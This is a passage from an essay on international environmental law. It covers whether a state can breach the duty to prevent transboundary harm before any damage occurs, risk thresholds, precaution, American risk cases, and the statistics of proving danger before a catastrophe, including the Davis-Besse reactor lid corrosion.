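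In that case the remedy might not have changed much, since Nicaragua obtained a declaration anyway. It would change more for State B, which studied its laboratory and warned its neighbour but did not repair the filters. Under Brunnée's reading, State B breaches the harm prevention duty once a reasonable ministry would have made the repairs, and its neighbour could then demand new filters.

Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, highlights an example from the Court that also suggests a state can breach its duty without damage. A state may be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence by not passing the laws and regulations needed to limit private companies' emissions. The wrong in this example is the state's failure to regulate. Foster notes that proof of causation would become relevant if a state sought reparation.

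The climate opinion is in tension with the Bosnian Genocide judgment, which made responsibility depend on the event occurring. The Court was aware of that judgment in 2025, since it cited it for the idea that due diligence depends on each state's circumstances. The two decisions are consistent if the duty to prevent harm is a duty to respond to a risk, which would put it outside article 14(3)'s rule on preventing a given event. Otherwise, the Court has moved away from its 2007 position.

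### How much the opinion settles

A court in a future dispute could resist Brunnée's reading on several grounds.

The opinion's most obvious limitation is that it is advisory, so no state has lost a case because of it. But Foster points out that advisory opinions often clarify binding law, and a unanimous opinion is harder to dismiss than a divided one.

Many governments have also endorsed the opinion as a whole. In May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution supporting it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. 24 Chasa's *Общото събрание на ООН подкрепи становище на Международния съд*, a Bulgarian news report, says the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the states that voted against, and India and Turkey among those that abstained. The American representative objected to what she called inappropriate political demands about fossil fuels. The vote is good evidence that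 most states accept the Court's general account of climate law, but much weaker evidence about whether a state can break the harm prevention duty without causing harm, because a government could support the resolution without considering that point.

A more technical doubt is that the General Assembly asked the Court about the consequences for states that "have caused significant harm". The Court's heading for that part of the opinion also refers to acts and omissions that cause such harm, and the passages on responsibility without harm, in paragraphs 433 and 445, come under that heading. A sceptical judge could treat them as remarks the Court did not need to make, since it was dealing with states whose conduct had done damage. The opposite view has some support, because the summary at the front of the United Nations text attributes the legal consequences to the breach of a state's obligations,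 and the Court addressed those consequences in general terms, without judging any particular country.

Climate change is also an imperfect test of breach without damage because the harm has already begun. According to Foster, the signs of climate change that the Court noted include rising temperatures, rising seas, extreme weather and damage to ecosystems. The judges therefore did not have to consider a danger that had caused no damage. Their difficulty was connecting one country's conduct with particular losses when many countries had contributed.

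Paragraph 445 is stronger evidence than paragraph 433 that a breach can come before any harm, because it refers to the existence of harm and not only to its cause. If cessation applies even where no harm exists, some breaches must come before any harm. Paragraph 433 opens the Court's discussion of causation, so a cautious reader might apply it only to problems of proof. On that reading, a complaining state need not prove which losses came from which country, but some harm may still have to exist somewhere.

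But the breach in question might be of some other duty. Paragraphs 427, 433 and 445 are in the part of the opinion on state responsibility, where the Court was applying the general rules on breaches of any duty. Under those rules, whether a breach requires harm depends on the duty. The words "whether that act causes harm or not" are true, for example, of a state that fails to carry out an assessment, so they cannot by themselves establish whether a breach of the harm prevention duty requires harm.

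Brunnée's argument therefore depends mainly on the earlier passages about the content of the duty. There the Court treated risk as the trigger and due diligence as the standard. It described precautions, scientific information, international standards and procedural steps as determining or making up the required care. Harm matters in this account because the duty covers only risks of significant harm. But a careless state could not use the account to claim that it has performed its duty simply because no harm has occurred.

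Brunnée's reading is the best account of the opinion, and it makes better sense of a duty of effort than the 2015 judgment does, but the issue is not settled. In the road case, the Court could have found a breach of the harm prevention duty without significant harm, but did not. It has now explained the law differently, but in an opinion about a danger that is already doing damage. A contentious case about a neglected reactor, a corroding tank or a leaking laboratory that had harmed nobody would show whether the judges are willing to find a breach on the basis of the new explanation.

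### The Institute's resolution

On 27 August 2025, five weeks after the climate opinion, the Institute of International Law adopted *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) in Rabat. The resolution restates the harm prevention duty in terms of risk. The Institute is a learned society whose resolutions do not bind states but can influence courts.

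Article 2 requires states to prevent harm in accordance with the substantive and procedural obligations in the resolution. Article 3 requires due diligence over activities that "entail or may entail a risk of harm", which includes adopting rules for companies and enforcing them with enough vigilance. Under article 5, a state must ensure that somebody assesses the risk before it undertakes or permits an activity that may plausibly cause harm. A state can fail to do any of these things even if the environment is not damaged. Article 7 allows other states to invoke responsibility for a breach of these obligations and does not list harm as a condition.

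No article expressly provides that a state can be in breach without causing harm, but the preparatory work is clearer. In *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, an interim report for the Institute, Brunnée and Schrijver (2023) wrote that the obligations "do not presuppose causation of actual harm". Significant harm matters because it defines the kind of risk that triggers the preventive duties. They also acknowledged that the International Court of Justice did not appear to regard a purely procedural breach as a breach of the harm prevention rule, and proposed to clarify the relationship between the two.

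The resolution gives useful but not independent support to Brunnée's reading of the climate opinion, because she and Nico Schrijver were the Institute's two rapporteurs on the subject. The preamble also refers to clarifying and progressively developing the rules, which suggests that the Institute was doing more than recording what states already accepted. The resolution covers only the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, so it would apply to a company whose mining threatened the deep ocean but not to a laboratory whose virus threatened a neighbour's cattle.

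### The Commission returns to due diligence

The International Law Commission, whose 2001 articles left the timing of breach unclear, has begun to study due diligence across international law. In 2025 it added the topic to its programme and appointed one of its members, Penelope Ridings, as special rapporteur to prepare reports for the others to debate. The United Nations' guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law*, records her first report in 2026 and describes the topic as work in progress.

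The Commission is dealing with a disagreement about what due diligence is. According to the lecture summary in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (Ridings, 2026), scholars used to see it as a separate duty under customary law, but in recent decades they have come to see it as a standard of conduct attached to another duty, such as protecting the environment or preventing genocide. The disagreement affects when a breach occurs. Carelessness alone should breach a free-standing duty to be diligent. If diligence is only a standard, the timing depends on the duty it is attached to, and that duty might not be breached until harm occurs.

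Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission speaking for himself, addressed the problem in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* when the Commission debated the report in July. Ridings had found it paradoxical that due diligence seems to aim at a result but works as a standard of conduct. Oyarzábal thought the paradox disappears because the relevant result is performing the required conduct. For State B, that result would be a repaired filter or a closed laboratory, and the ministry would fail to achieve it on the day a reasonable government would have acted.

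Oyarzábal also wanted to separate three ideas that courts and governments often treat as one. He suggested treating the rule against allowing harmful activities as the broad foundation. The prevention principle would apply that rule in environmental law, where it requires states to respond to a risk of significant harm. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether they had complied. This scheme fits Brunnée's reading well, because it judges compliance by the care a state took. But Oyarzábal did not explicitly say that a state can breach the prevention principle without causing harm.

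Oyarzábal observed that most states in the climate proceedings had connected due diligence with primary rules. But he agreed with Ridings that it was too early for the Commission to take a firm position on whether diligence belongs among the primary rules or the secondary rules on responsibility. He asked for a second report with a wider survey of cases and state practice, and for closer study of the link with state responsibility.

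Governments can respond when the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, debates the Commission's work. The debate is due to begin on 26 October 2026, and the United Nations' *Report of the International Law Commission* lists meetings until 28 October. Governments' statements could matter more than those of the Commission's members, because custom comes from states. Ridings reports in *International Law Commission* that states have also been asked for examples of their practice to help with her second report. The most useful examples would be cases where one government accused another of breaking the law by neglecting a dangerous activity that had not yet harmed anyone, and the accused government defended its precautions instead of pointing to the absence of damage.

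## How much risk brings the duty into force

The 2025 climate opinion suggests that a state can break the harm prevention duty just by failing to respond to a risk. If so, it matters how large a risk must be to bring the duty into force. A state could complain about any factory near its border if every conceivable danger were enough. But if harm had to be nearly certain, a government would have no duty to supervise a reactor until the reactor was about to fail.

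International law has no numerical threshold. Courts and the International Law Commission consider how likely the harm is together with how bad it would be, and they judge both by what a well-informed person could have known at the time.

### Likely harm and disastrous harm

Article 2(a) of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) defines the risk that makes the rules on prevention apply. The definition includes a high probability of causing significant harm across a border and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". An activity has to fit only one of these descriptions, because the commentary joins them with "or", although the article itself uses "and".

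The Commission took the idea of combining probability and severity from a 1990 European code of conduct on accidental pollution of shared rivers and lakes.

Suppose an accident at any of three sites near a border would cause losses in the neighbouring state. Each site's expected loss, meaning its average yearly loss over a very long period, is the yearly chance of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

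| Site | Chance of an accident in a year | Loss to the neighbour | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dye works | 10% | $20 million | $2 million |
| Reactor | 1 in 100,000 | $200 billion | $2 million |
| Warehouse | 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | $200 |

The definition covers the dye works because an accident there is likely. A 10% chance each year means about a 65% chance of at least one accident in ten years. It covers the reactor because an accident, though very unlikely, would be a disaster. It does not cover the warehouse. The Commission wrote that the definition excludes activities with a very low probability of causing merely significant harm, since otherwise states would owe preventive duties for virtually any activity.

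The dam upstream of a third town might have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion flood. Its expected loss is also $2 million a year, but the flood is neither likely nor as disastrous as a reactor accident. The Commission chose the word "includes" to show that the definition covers a spectrum of risks, so the dam probably falls within it.

The example assumes that a $20 million loss is significant. According to the International Law Commission, significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real and objectively measurable detrimental effect on something like health, industry, farming or the environment. The threshold also involves a value judgement that can change. For example, a government might drain a marsh when no one considers the loss significant, and learn years later that the marsh had protected a neighbour's fisheries.

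Two activities with the same expected loss can require different levels of care. The Commission used the term "ultrahazardous" for activities whose danger rarely materialises but would be grave if it did. It expected governments to adopt much stricter policies for them and to enforce those policies more vigorously. The reactor therefore needs closer supervision than the dye works, although their expected losses are equal. The stricter treatment makes sense because no payment could reverse the deaths from a reactor accident, and few operators could pay $200 billion, whereas the owner of the dye works could insure against a $20 million claim and pay it.

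The Commission decided against attaching a list of dangerous activities to the articles because it would have been incomplete and soon out of date. The risk also depends mainly on where and how somebody carries out the activity, except for a few ultrahazardous activities. The warehouse might come within the definition if its owner filled it with explosives or moved it next to the neighbour's reservoir.

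The danger must come from the physical consequences of an activity. The articles do not apply when a state raises interest rates and ruins its neighbour's exporters. They cover the risk that stockpiled weapons will explode in storage, but not the risk that the state will fire them in a war.

The articles never became a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), the International Law Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of them. The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, records no treaty based on them. Article 2(a) is therefore not binding by itself, but the International Court of Justice used much the same test in 2025.

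In its climate opinion, the Court wrote that whether an activity poses a risk of significant harm depends on both "the probability or foreseeability" of the harm and its severity. It took these words from a 2024 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. States must also consider the long-term risks of present activities. The Court did not mention a percentage or a sum of money.

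The risk also does not have to come from a single source. Many factories and power stations may together create a danger that none of them would create alone, and the Court held that the duty applies even if nobody can work out each state's share. States must therefore assess the cumulative effects of the activities they carry out or permit.

### When nobody knows the probability

Calculating an expected loss helps only if the probability is roughly right. Twenty years of records would show whether the dye works had an accident about once a decade. But twenty years without an accident at the reactor would be of little use in checking a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, so engineers have to estimate that chance from a model of the plant.

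Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers' model leaves out a design flaw, and that with this flaw the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then:

(99% × 1 in 100,000) + (1% × 1 in 100) = about 1 in 9,100

The small possibility that the model is wrong raises the expected loss from $2 million to about $22 million a year. A government that looked only at the engineers' original figure would miss roughly nine-tenths of that loss.

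The 1% in this calculation is a guess. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in a million, the expected yearly loss is between $200,000 and $200 million. An average of the two would look precise but hide that the experts disagree by a factor of a thousand.

Expected loss can also make a fanciful danger look serious. An imagined disaster a thousand times worse than the reactor accident, and assumed to be a thousand times less likely, has the same expected loss of $2 million a year. Article 2(a) sets no minimum probability for disastrous harm, so a court could not exclude such a danger by arithmetic alone and would have to ask whether any evidence supports it.

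The Court wrote "probability or foreseeability", so the duty can apply even when nobody can give a reliable figure for the risk. A judge can still ask whether a careful government would have seen that the harm might happen. Neither the Commission nor the Court required states to calculate an expected loss.

### What a state should have known

A risk can exist even if the people running an activity are unaware of it. The International Law Commission defined risk by the possible harm that a properly informed observer knew or should have known about. If published studies show that a solvent used at the dye works can explode, there is a risk even if the directors have never read the studies. The International Court of Justice also held in the climate opinion that whether a risk exists is an objective question.

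In the Commission's view, the same test means that harm does not prove an activity was risky if no properly informed observer could have known of the danger at the time. If the solvent exploded because of a chemical reaction that no scientist had ever observed, the explosion would not show that the government should have guarded against the danger beforehand.

An activity that was safe when a government approved it can become dangerous later. The Commission gave the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. Scientists may also discover a weakness in a material that builders have used for decades. In either case the rules on prevention start to apply, and the government cannot answer a neighbouring state's complaint by pointing to the original permit.

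A state that chooses not to look for dangers is still bound by the duty. The Commission wrote that states do not generally bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but must take, and keep taking, appropriate measures to identify dangerous activities. The Court likewise held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk. But a poor state that cannot obtain this information, or act on it properly, may not be at fault for failing to prevent the harm.

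Suppose the owner of the dye works has secret tests showing that a valve is likely to fail. There is a risk, because a properly informed observer would know of the danger. But the government is in breach only if it knew or should have known about the valve, which the Commission treated as a separate condition. A neighbouring state might meet that condition by showing that any competent inspection would have found the fault. Its case would be weaker if the owner had forged the test results and hidden the valve behind a wall.

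### Plausible indications

The case is harder when scientists disagree about whether there is any danger. Under the precautionary approach, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. In its 2011 seabed opinion, the chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) made this approach part of due diligence.

*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (ITLOS, 2011) held that mining regulations had turned the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text, into a binding obligation for states that sponsor seabed mining companies. It also held that precaution is part of those states' general duty of due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply.

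This duty applies when the scientific evidence is insufficient "but where there are plausible indications of potential risks". The chamber found support in a 1999 dispute over southern bluefin tuna, in which the Tribunal could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence but still considered measures to protect the fish urgent.

Principle 15 is narrower than the chamber's test of plausible indications. As the chamber noted, Principle 15 concerns threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls on states to take cost-effective measures according to their capabilities. In the Commission's terms, harm can be significant without being serious. If scientists disagree about whether fumes from the dye works will slightly reduce a neighbour's harvest, Principle 15 may not apply, but the chamber's test might, because it refers to damage without specifying that it be serious or irreversible.

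Brunnée describes the chamber's approach as a bridge between preventing known dangers and taking precautions against uncertain ones. She thinks its most important effect is to lower the level of risk at which procedural duties begin, especially the duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment. Writing before the climate opinion, she thought it was not yet clear whether states would accept this approach in practice.

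In 2025 the International Court of Justice adopted the chamber's test and applied it to states in general, not only sponsoring states. But the Court's wording, in the United Nations text, varies in strength. States "are required" to take appropriate measures where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk, while they "should" not hold back because of scientific uncertainty. The Court also said that the precautionary approach, "where applicable", guides states in determining how much care they must take. A government could argue that guidance is weaker than an obligation. This argument would help little if the government had ignored a plausible warning altogether, because the Court expressly treated such disregard as a failure of due diligence. It would help more if the government had taken some precautions and was accused of not taking enough.

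Stronger evidence increases the care that states must take. The Court expects more of every state when there is generally recognised evidence that significant harm is highly probable. High probability is therefore one reason why a state may have to do more once the duty applies, not the threshold for the duty itself.

### Foreseeable risk, uncertain risk and conjecture

State B's virus laboratory illustrates the difference between a foreseeable risk, an uncertain risk and mere conjecture. The risk from its faulty filters is foreseeable because inspectors know that the filters leak and that the virus kills cattle, even if nobody can calculate the chance of an escape this year. The ministry must repair the filters or close the laboratory.

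Suppose the laboratory acquires a new strain of the virus. In one experiment the strain infects sheep, but two other teams cannot reproduce the result. The risk to the neighbour's sheep is uncertain, but the ministry has a plausible indication of danger and should respond without waiting for scientists to agree. It might pay for a fourth experiment and require stricter containment until the results arrive.

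Finally, suppose a newspaper columnist suggests that the strain might one day attack wheat. He has no experimental evidence and cannot explain how a cattle virus would infect a plant. This is conjecture, and the ministry does not have to protect the neighbour's wheat. It must still follow research on the strain, and one credible experiment on wheat could turn the conjecture into an uncertain risk.

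The boundary between uncertain risk and conjecture is the hardest to draw, because neither the Court nor the chamber defined "plausible". A judge would probably look for a known mechanism, an experimental result, a similar accident elsewhere or a reasoned warning from qualified people. Much of the disagreement over whether advanced AI meets the test is about this boundary.

A state's response can also vary with the evidence because, in the Commission's view, care should be proportionate to the risk. The single experiment on sheep justifies another experiment, which costs little, but might not justify closing the laboratory for good. Judges can more easily accept a low threshold of evidence if the duty initially requires the government only to investigate. If every plausible warning required it to close a plant, they would have good reason to demand strong evidence first.

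### How American courts have measured danger

National courts have more experience than international courts in deciding how much risk justifies action before anyone is hurt. Their judgments interpret particular statutes and do not bind other countries. The American cases below also concern when an agency *may* regulate, whereas the harm prevention duty determines when a state *must* act. Judges may reasonably let an agency act on evidence too weak to condemn a government for doing nothing.

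In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered the regulation of lead in petrol. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. The EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

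Everybody agreed that lead was poisonous in high concentrations and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old lead paint. Once lead was in the blood, nobody could tell where it had come from. The manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, and that it had to judge the additives without counting other sources of lead.

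The judges upheld the regulations by five votes to four. They reasoned that a town can be endangered without being harmed, as when a hurricane threatens it but misses. They also allowed the EPA to consider how much the additives contributed to people's total exposure. Almost fifty years later, the International Court of Justice similarly held that states must assess the combined effects of many sources of greenhouse gases.

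Ethyl then argued that harm had to be at least probable, even if it didn't have to be actual. The D.C. Circuit rejected this too, saying that a "lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger public health, as can a greater risk of a lesser harm. Article 2(a) contains the same idea, although the American judges were writing 25 years earlier and about a domestic statute.

They relied on a 1975 case in which another federal appeals court considered a mining company that discharged asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to several towns. No one had shown that swallowing the fibres caused cancer, but doctors had a respectable theory that it might. The court found that the waste endangered health because cancer was such a grave harm. Since the risk was fairly remote, the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering it to stop at once.

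Four years after *Ethyl*, the U.S. Supreme Court read a different statute more strictly in the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It reasoned that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was known to be safe, so employers had to reduce exposure as far as they feasibly could.

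The Court struck down the new limit, although no single opinion won a majority. In the leading opinion, Justice Stevens wrote that a workplace can be safe without being free of all risk, just as people drive cars and breathe city air without considering these activities unsafe. Before setting a new limit, OSHA had to find that the existing one left workers at significant risk, and it had not done so. Thousands of chemicals were known or suspected carcinogens, so OSHA's theory would have allowed it to impose enormous costs for little benefit.

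Stevens illustrated significant risk with two examples. He said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal might well be. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA did not have to calculate exact odds.

Most real cases fall between these two figures, and a risk can look larger when it is measured over a longer period. An industry witness estimated that existing benzene levels would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. That is at most one death a year for every 90,000 workers, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. The career figure is much closer to Stevens's example of a risk that might be significant. The Court did not decide whether a risk of this size would be enough, because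 OSHA had not based its limit on such a finding.

Stevens also placed the burden of proof on the agency, which had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. Proof that workers probably faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying could be enough. The agency could also use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Powell did not join this part of the opinion, so it carries less authority than the requirement to find a significant risk.

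The same distinction would help a state that complains about its neighbour's reactor, because the state could try to prove only that the reactor probably has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. Requiring proof that a disaster is probable would exclude nearly every ultrahazardous activity, even though article 2(a) is meant to cover such activities.

The *Ethyl* and *Benzene* cases are easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest. The EPA won in *Ethyl* after finding that lead posed a significant risk to city children, while OSHA lost in *Benzene* because it had made no comparable finding. Neither court required an identified victim, and Stevens said expressly that agencies need not wait for workers to die. But his opinion shows why merely stating that no exposure is safe should not be enough to bring a duty into force, since a neighbour could say the same about trivial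 traces of a chemical in a river.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

Critics of precaution object that it can forbid anything, because doing nothing also carries risks. Closing State B's laboratory would prevent the virus from escaping, but might also delay a vaccine and allow the disease to kill more cattle. If a plausible risk of serious harm were enough to forbid an activity, the ministry could neither keep the laboratory open nor close it.

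This is a good objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which oblige governments to act against harm that is plausible but uncertain. In a paper on deep-sea mining, SPREP, an environmental organisation of Pacific island governments, accepts that strong versions may offer the greatest protection but cannot distinguish between several risks.

The version in the Rio Declaration is weaker because Principle 15 calls only for cost-effective measures. It does not require the government to ban every activity that might be harmful, and a ban that created more danger than it removed would hardly be cost-effective. Under this version, the ministry could keep the laboratory open, repair its filters and test the new strain. The EPA likewise reduced lead gradually instead of banning it overnight.

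Lawmakers can also require regulators to examine the alternatives. Before the EPA could prohibit a fuel additive, it had to find that the likely replacement would not endanger public health to the same or a greater degree. The D.C. Circuit noted that this was the only conclusion the statute expressly required the agency to "find" before regulating an additive for health reasons.

The International Court of Justice expects states to use readily available technologies against a risk, but with "prudence and caution" if those technologies create further risks. It also expects states to share information, partly so that measures against climate change do not themselves cause significant harm across borders. A government cannot defend a dangerous project merely by saying that its purpose is protective.

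The scope of the harm prevention duty answers another part of the objection. The 2001 articles concern harm that one state's activities may cause in another. If State B closes its laboratory and its own farmers lose a vaccine, it has not breached its duty to its neighbour. The decision may be foolish, but the law does not treat every risk of inaction as equal to a risk that one state imposes on another.

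This answer fails when a state has a duty to protect others and the means of protection are dangerous. Both action and inaction may then carry plausible risks of disaster, and no general rule about precaution can determine which risk to accept. A court can still examine how the government made its choice. It could find a lack of diligence, without deciding which risk was greater, if the government studied only one of the two risks, ignored new evidence, or refused to consult the states that would suffer if it was wrong.

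## Gradual harm, sudden catastrophe and proof before a failure

Even when a risk is large enough to trigger the duty to prevent harm, a state that accuses its neighbour of carelessness has to prove it. How hard that is depends on how the harm would occur. Gradual harm builds up slowly enough for people to measure it while they can still change what they are doing. A sudden catastrophe is a very large harm caused by one failure, with little or no damage beforehand.

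### A polluted lake and a neglected reactor

Suppose a tannery discharges chromium into a lake that two countries share. In three years the concentration rises from 10 to 16 micrograms per litre. At that rate it will take another 17 years to reach 50, the level at which the lake's fish would start to die. The neighbouring country can send the readings to the tannery's government, which can then no longer claim ignorance. If the government orders the tannery to treat its waste and the readings keep rising, both countries will see that the treatment is inadequate. Under similar controls, the Trail smelter adjusted its output in response to readings from a recorder near the border.

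Reactor accidents provide no such readings. Suppose a well-run reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disastrous accident each year, and a neglected one has a 1-in-1,000 chance. The well-run reactor has a 99.98% chance of getting through twenty years without a disaster, and the neglected one has a 98% chance. A judge who saw only their accident records could not tell them apart, although the neglected reactor is a hundred times more likely to have a disaster in any given year.

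A careful government can therefore start with a moderate limit on the tannery's chromium and tighten it if necessary. A government overseeing the reactor cannot wait to learn from a first disaster, so it has to take most of its precautions before the reactor starts and keep them up for decades while nothing seems wrong.

The difference between gradual and sudden harm also affects the argument that a state breaches its duty only once harm occurs. Under that rule, the tannery's neighbour could complain when the first fish died, and the two governments might still save most of the stock. The delay would still do damage, since metals can stay in a lake bed long after a discharge stops. But the reactor's neighbour could complain only after the disaster that the duty was supposed to prevent.

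### What a clean record can prove

A government accused of neglecting a reactor may reply that the reactor has never had an accident. The strength of that defence depends on how long the reactor has run without one, and can be estimated with a short calculation.

1. Let *p* be the chance of an accident in a year. Assume that it is the same every year and that one year does not affect the next.
2. The chance of *n* years without an accident is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
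3. Find the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening: (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
4. Take natural logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
5. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

The result is the 95% upper bound on the accident rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no accidents would be below 5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no mortality. They gave it for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients still cannot rule out a death rate of 3%.

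| Reactor-years without an accident | Highest yearly accident rate that the record leaves open |
|---|---|
| 40 | about 7%, or 1 in 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 15,000 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. To support an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years from experience alone, a fleet of 400 reactors would have to run for 750 years without an accident. The first assumption in the calculation would fail long before then, because reactors age and engineers change reactor designs.

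State B, whose ministry ignored faulty filters at its laboratory for eleven months, has an even weaker defence. Eleven months is too short for the 3/*n* shortcut, but the full formula shows that going that long without a leak is consistent with a 24% chance of a leak every month.

The neighbour cannot rely much on these figures either. The upper bound is the highest rate that the record does not rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. A thousand reactor-years without a disaster prove neither that a reactor is safe nor that it has a 0.3% chance of disaster each year. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds, for example by multiplying the upper bounds for two separate barriers, compounds the pessimism.

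A better approach, recommended in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022), is to start from an estimate based on all the available information, then adjust it for the clean record. The paper's advice is that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For a reactor, the starting estimate might come from tests of its pumps and valves. But a short clean record will hardly change the starting estimate, so the answer depends heavily on it, and the two governments are likely to disagree about that estimate.

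### What can stand in for damage

An analysis of the design can substitute for observed damage. Engineers ask whether a plant would survive a broken pipe or a power cut, and whether a second barrier would hold if the first failed. A plant with no backup pump is plainly dangerous before anyone switches it on. But engineers can test a design only against failures they have thought of, and the builders may not have followed it.

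In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each would happen, and multiply by the chance that the safety systems would fail. Suppose a plant has three emergency pumps, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three pumps will fail together one time in a million. If there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance that a flood disables all three at once, the chance of losing every pump rises to roughly 1 in 10,000. An analyst who overlooked the flood would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

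Severe accidents have been more frequent than these assessments predicted. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), there had been three to five accidents worldwide that damaged a reactor core in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are counted as one accident or three. The most cautious prediction for light water reactors, the most common type, was one per 10,000 reactor-years, which would have meant about one accident over that period.

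How damaging this comparison is depends on which accidents and reactor-years are counted. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 19% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, but only about a 0.4% chance of five or more in 10,000. However, the three Fukushima reactors failed because of one earthquake and tsunami, so they are not independent accidents, and Chernobyl was not a light water reactor. The core damage figures are therefore suggestive, but not conclusive on their own.

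*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) similarly reports that almost all statistical studies have found that probabilistic assessment dramatically underestimates accident risk. It also cites experts who think reactors differ so much that nobody can assign a risk to a particular plant. If these experts are right, a worldwide accident rate gives governments good reason to distrust very small risk estimates, but it is weak evidence in a case against one government over one reactor.

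Near misses are more common than disasters, so investigators have more of them to study. Reyes's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, collects them. An event or defect counts as a precursor if it gives at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, or adds that much to the existing chance. But that chance is calculated with the same kind of model whose accuracy is in doubt. A high count can also be a sign of care, because operators who look harder for defects will find and report more of them.

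Inspection records show the actual condition of a plant, but they depend on the judgment of inspectors, who may see a warning sign and not understand it. An operator can also falsify the records. Departures from required procedure are easier to prove. A court can check whether a company tested a valve in March, as its licence required, without estimating any probabilities. But a missed test may matter very little, and a plant that follows every procedure can still be dangerous if the procedures are bad.

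### Davis-Besse: the hole in the reactor lid

In 2002, the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio came close to a serious accident. American authorities punished its operator even though no accident had happened.

The reactor sits in a steel vessel whose lid is about six inches thick. The control rods pass through 69 nozzles in the lid. The water inside is at a pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel.

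In early March 2002, while the reactor was shut down for refuelling, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side. Sound steel would have held it in place. The workers cleared away deposits of boric acid and found a cavity the size of a pineapple. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), acid leaking through the cracks had eaten through the lid down to its stainless steel lining. The lining was about three-eighths of an inch thick and was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold the vessel together.

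The leak had probably lasted six to eight years. Boric acid had piled up on the lid and clogged filters in the radiation monitoring equipment. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC's inspectors at the plant knew of such warning signs but did not recognise their importance. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) adds that the NRC rated the operator a "good performer" throughout, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

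The industry and its regulator had both considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and judged it unlikely, because they expected someone to notice a leaking nozzle first. Staff at the plant made a similar assumption. According to NEI Magazine, the NRC later complained that the staff had treated cracked nozzles as something that "can't happen", when the probability of an unacceptable event is always low.

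### The estimate that kept the reactor running

The NRC had come close to ordering Davis-Besse to shut down some months earlier. In August 2001, after cracked nozzles turned up at another plant, it asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their own nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor, then accepted a shutdown by 16 February as a compromise.

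The estimate behind this decision had two parts. The NRC put the chance that a nozzle would break off and let coolant escape at about 1 in 50 a year. It took from FirstEnergy a 1-in-370 chance that such a leak would go on to damage the core. Multiplied together, they come to about 1 in 18,500 a year:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054

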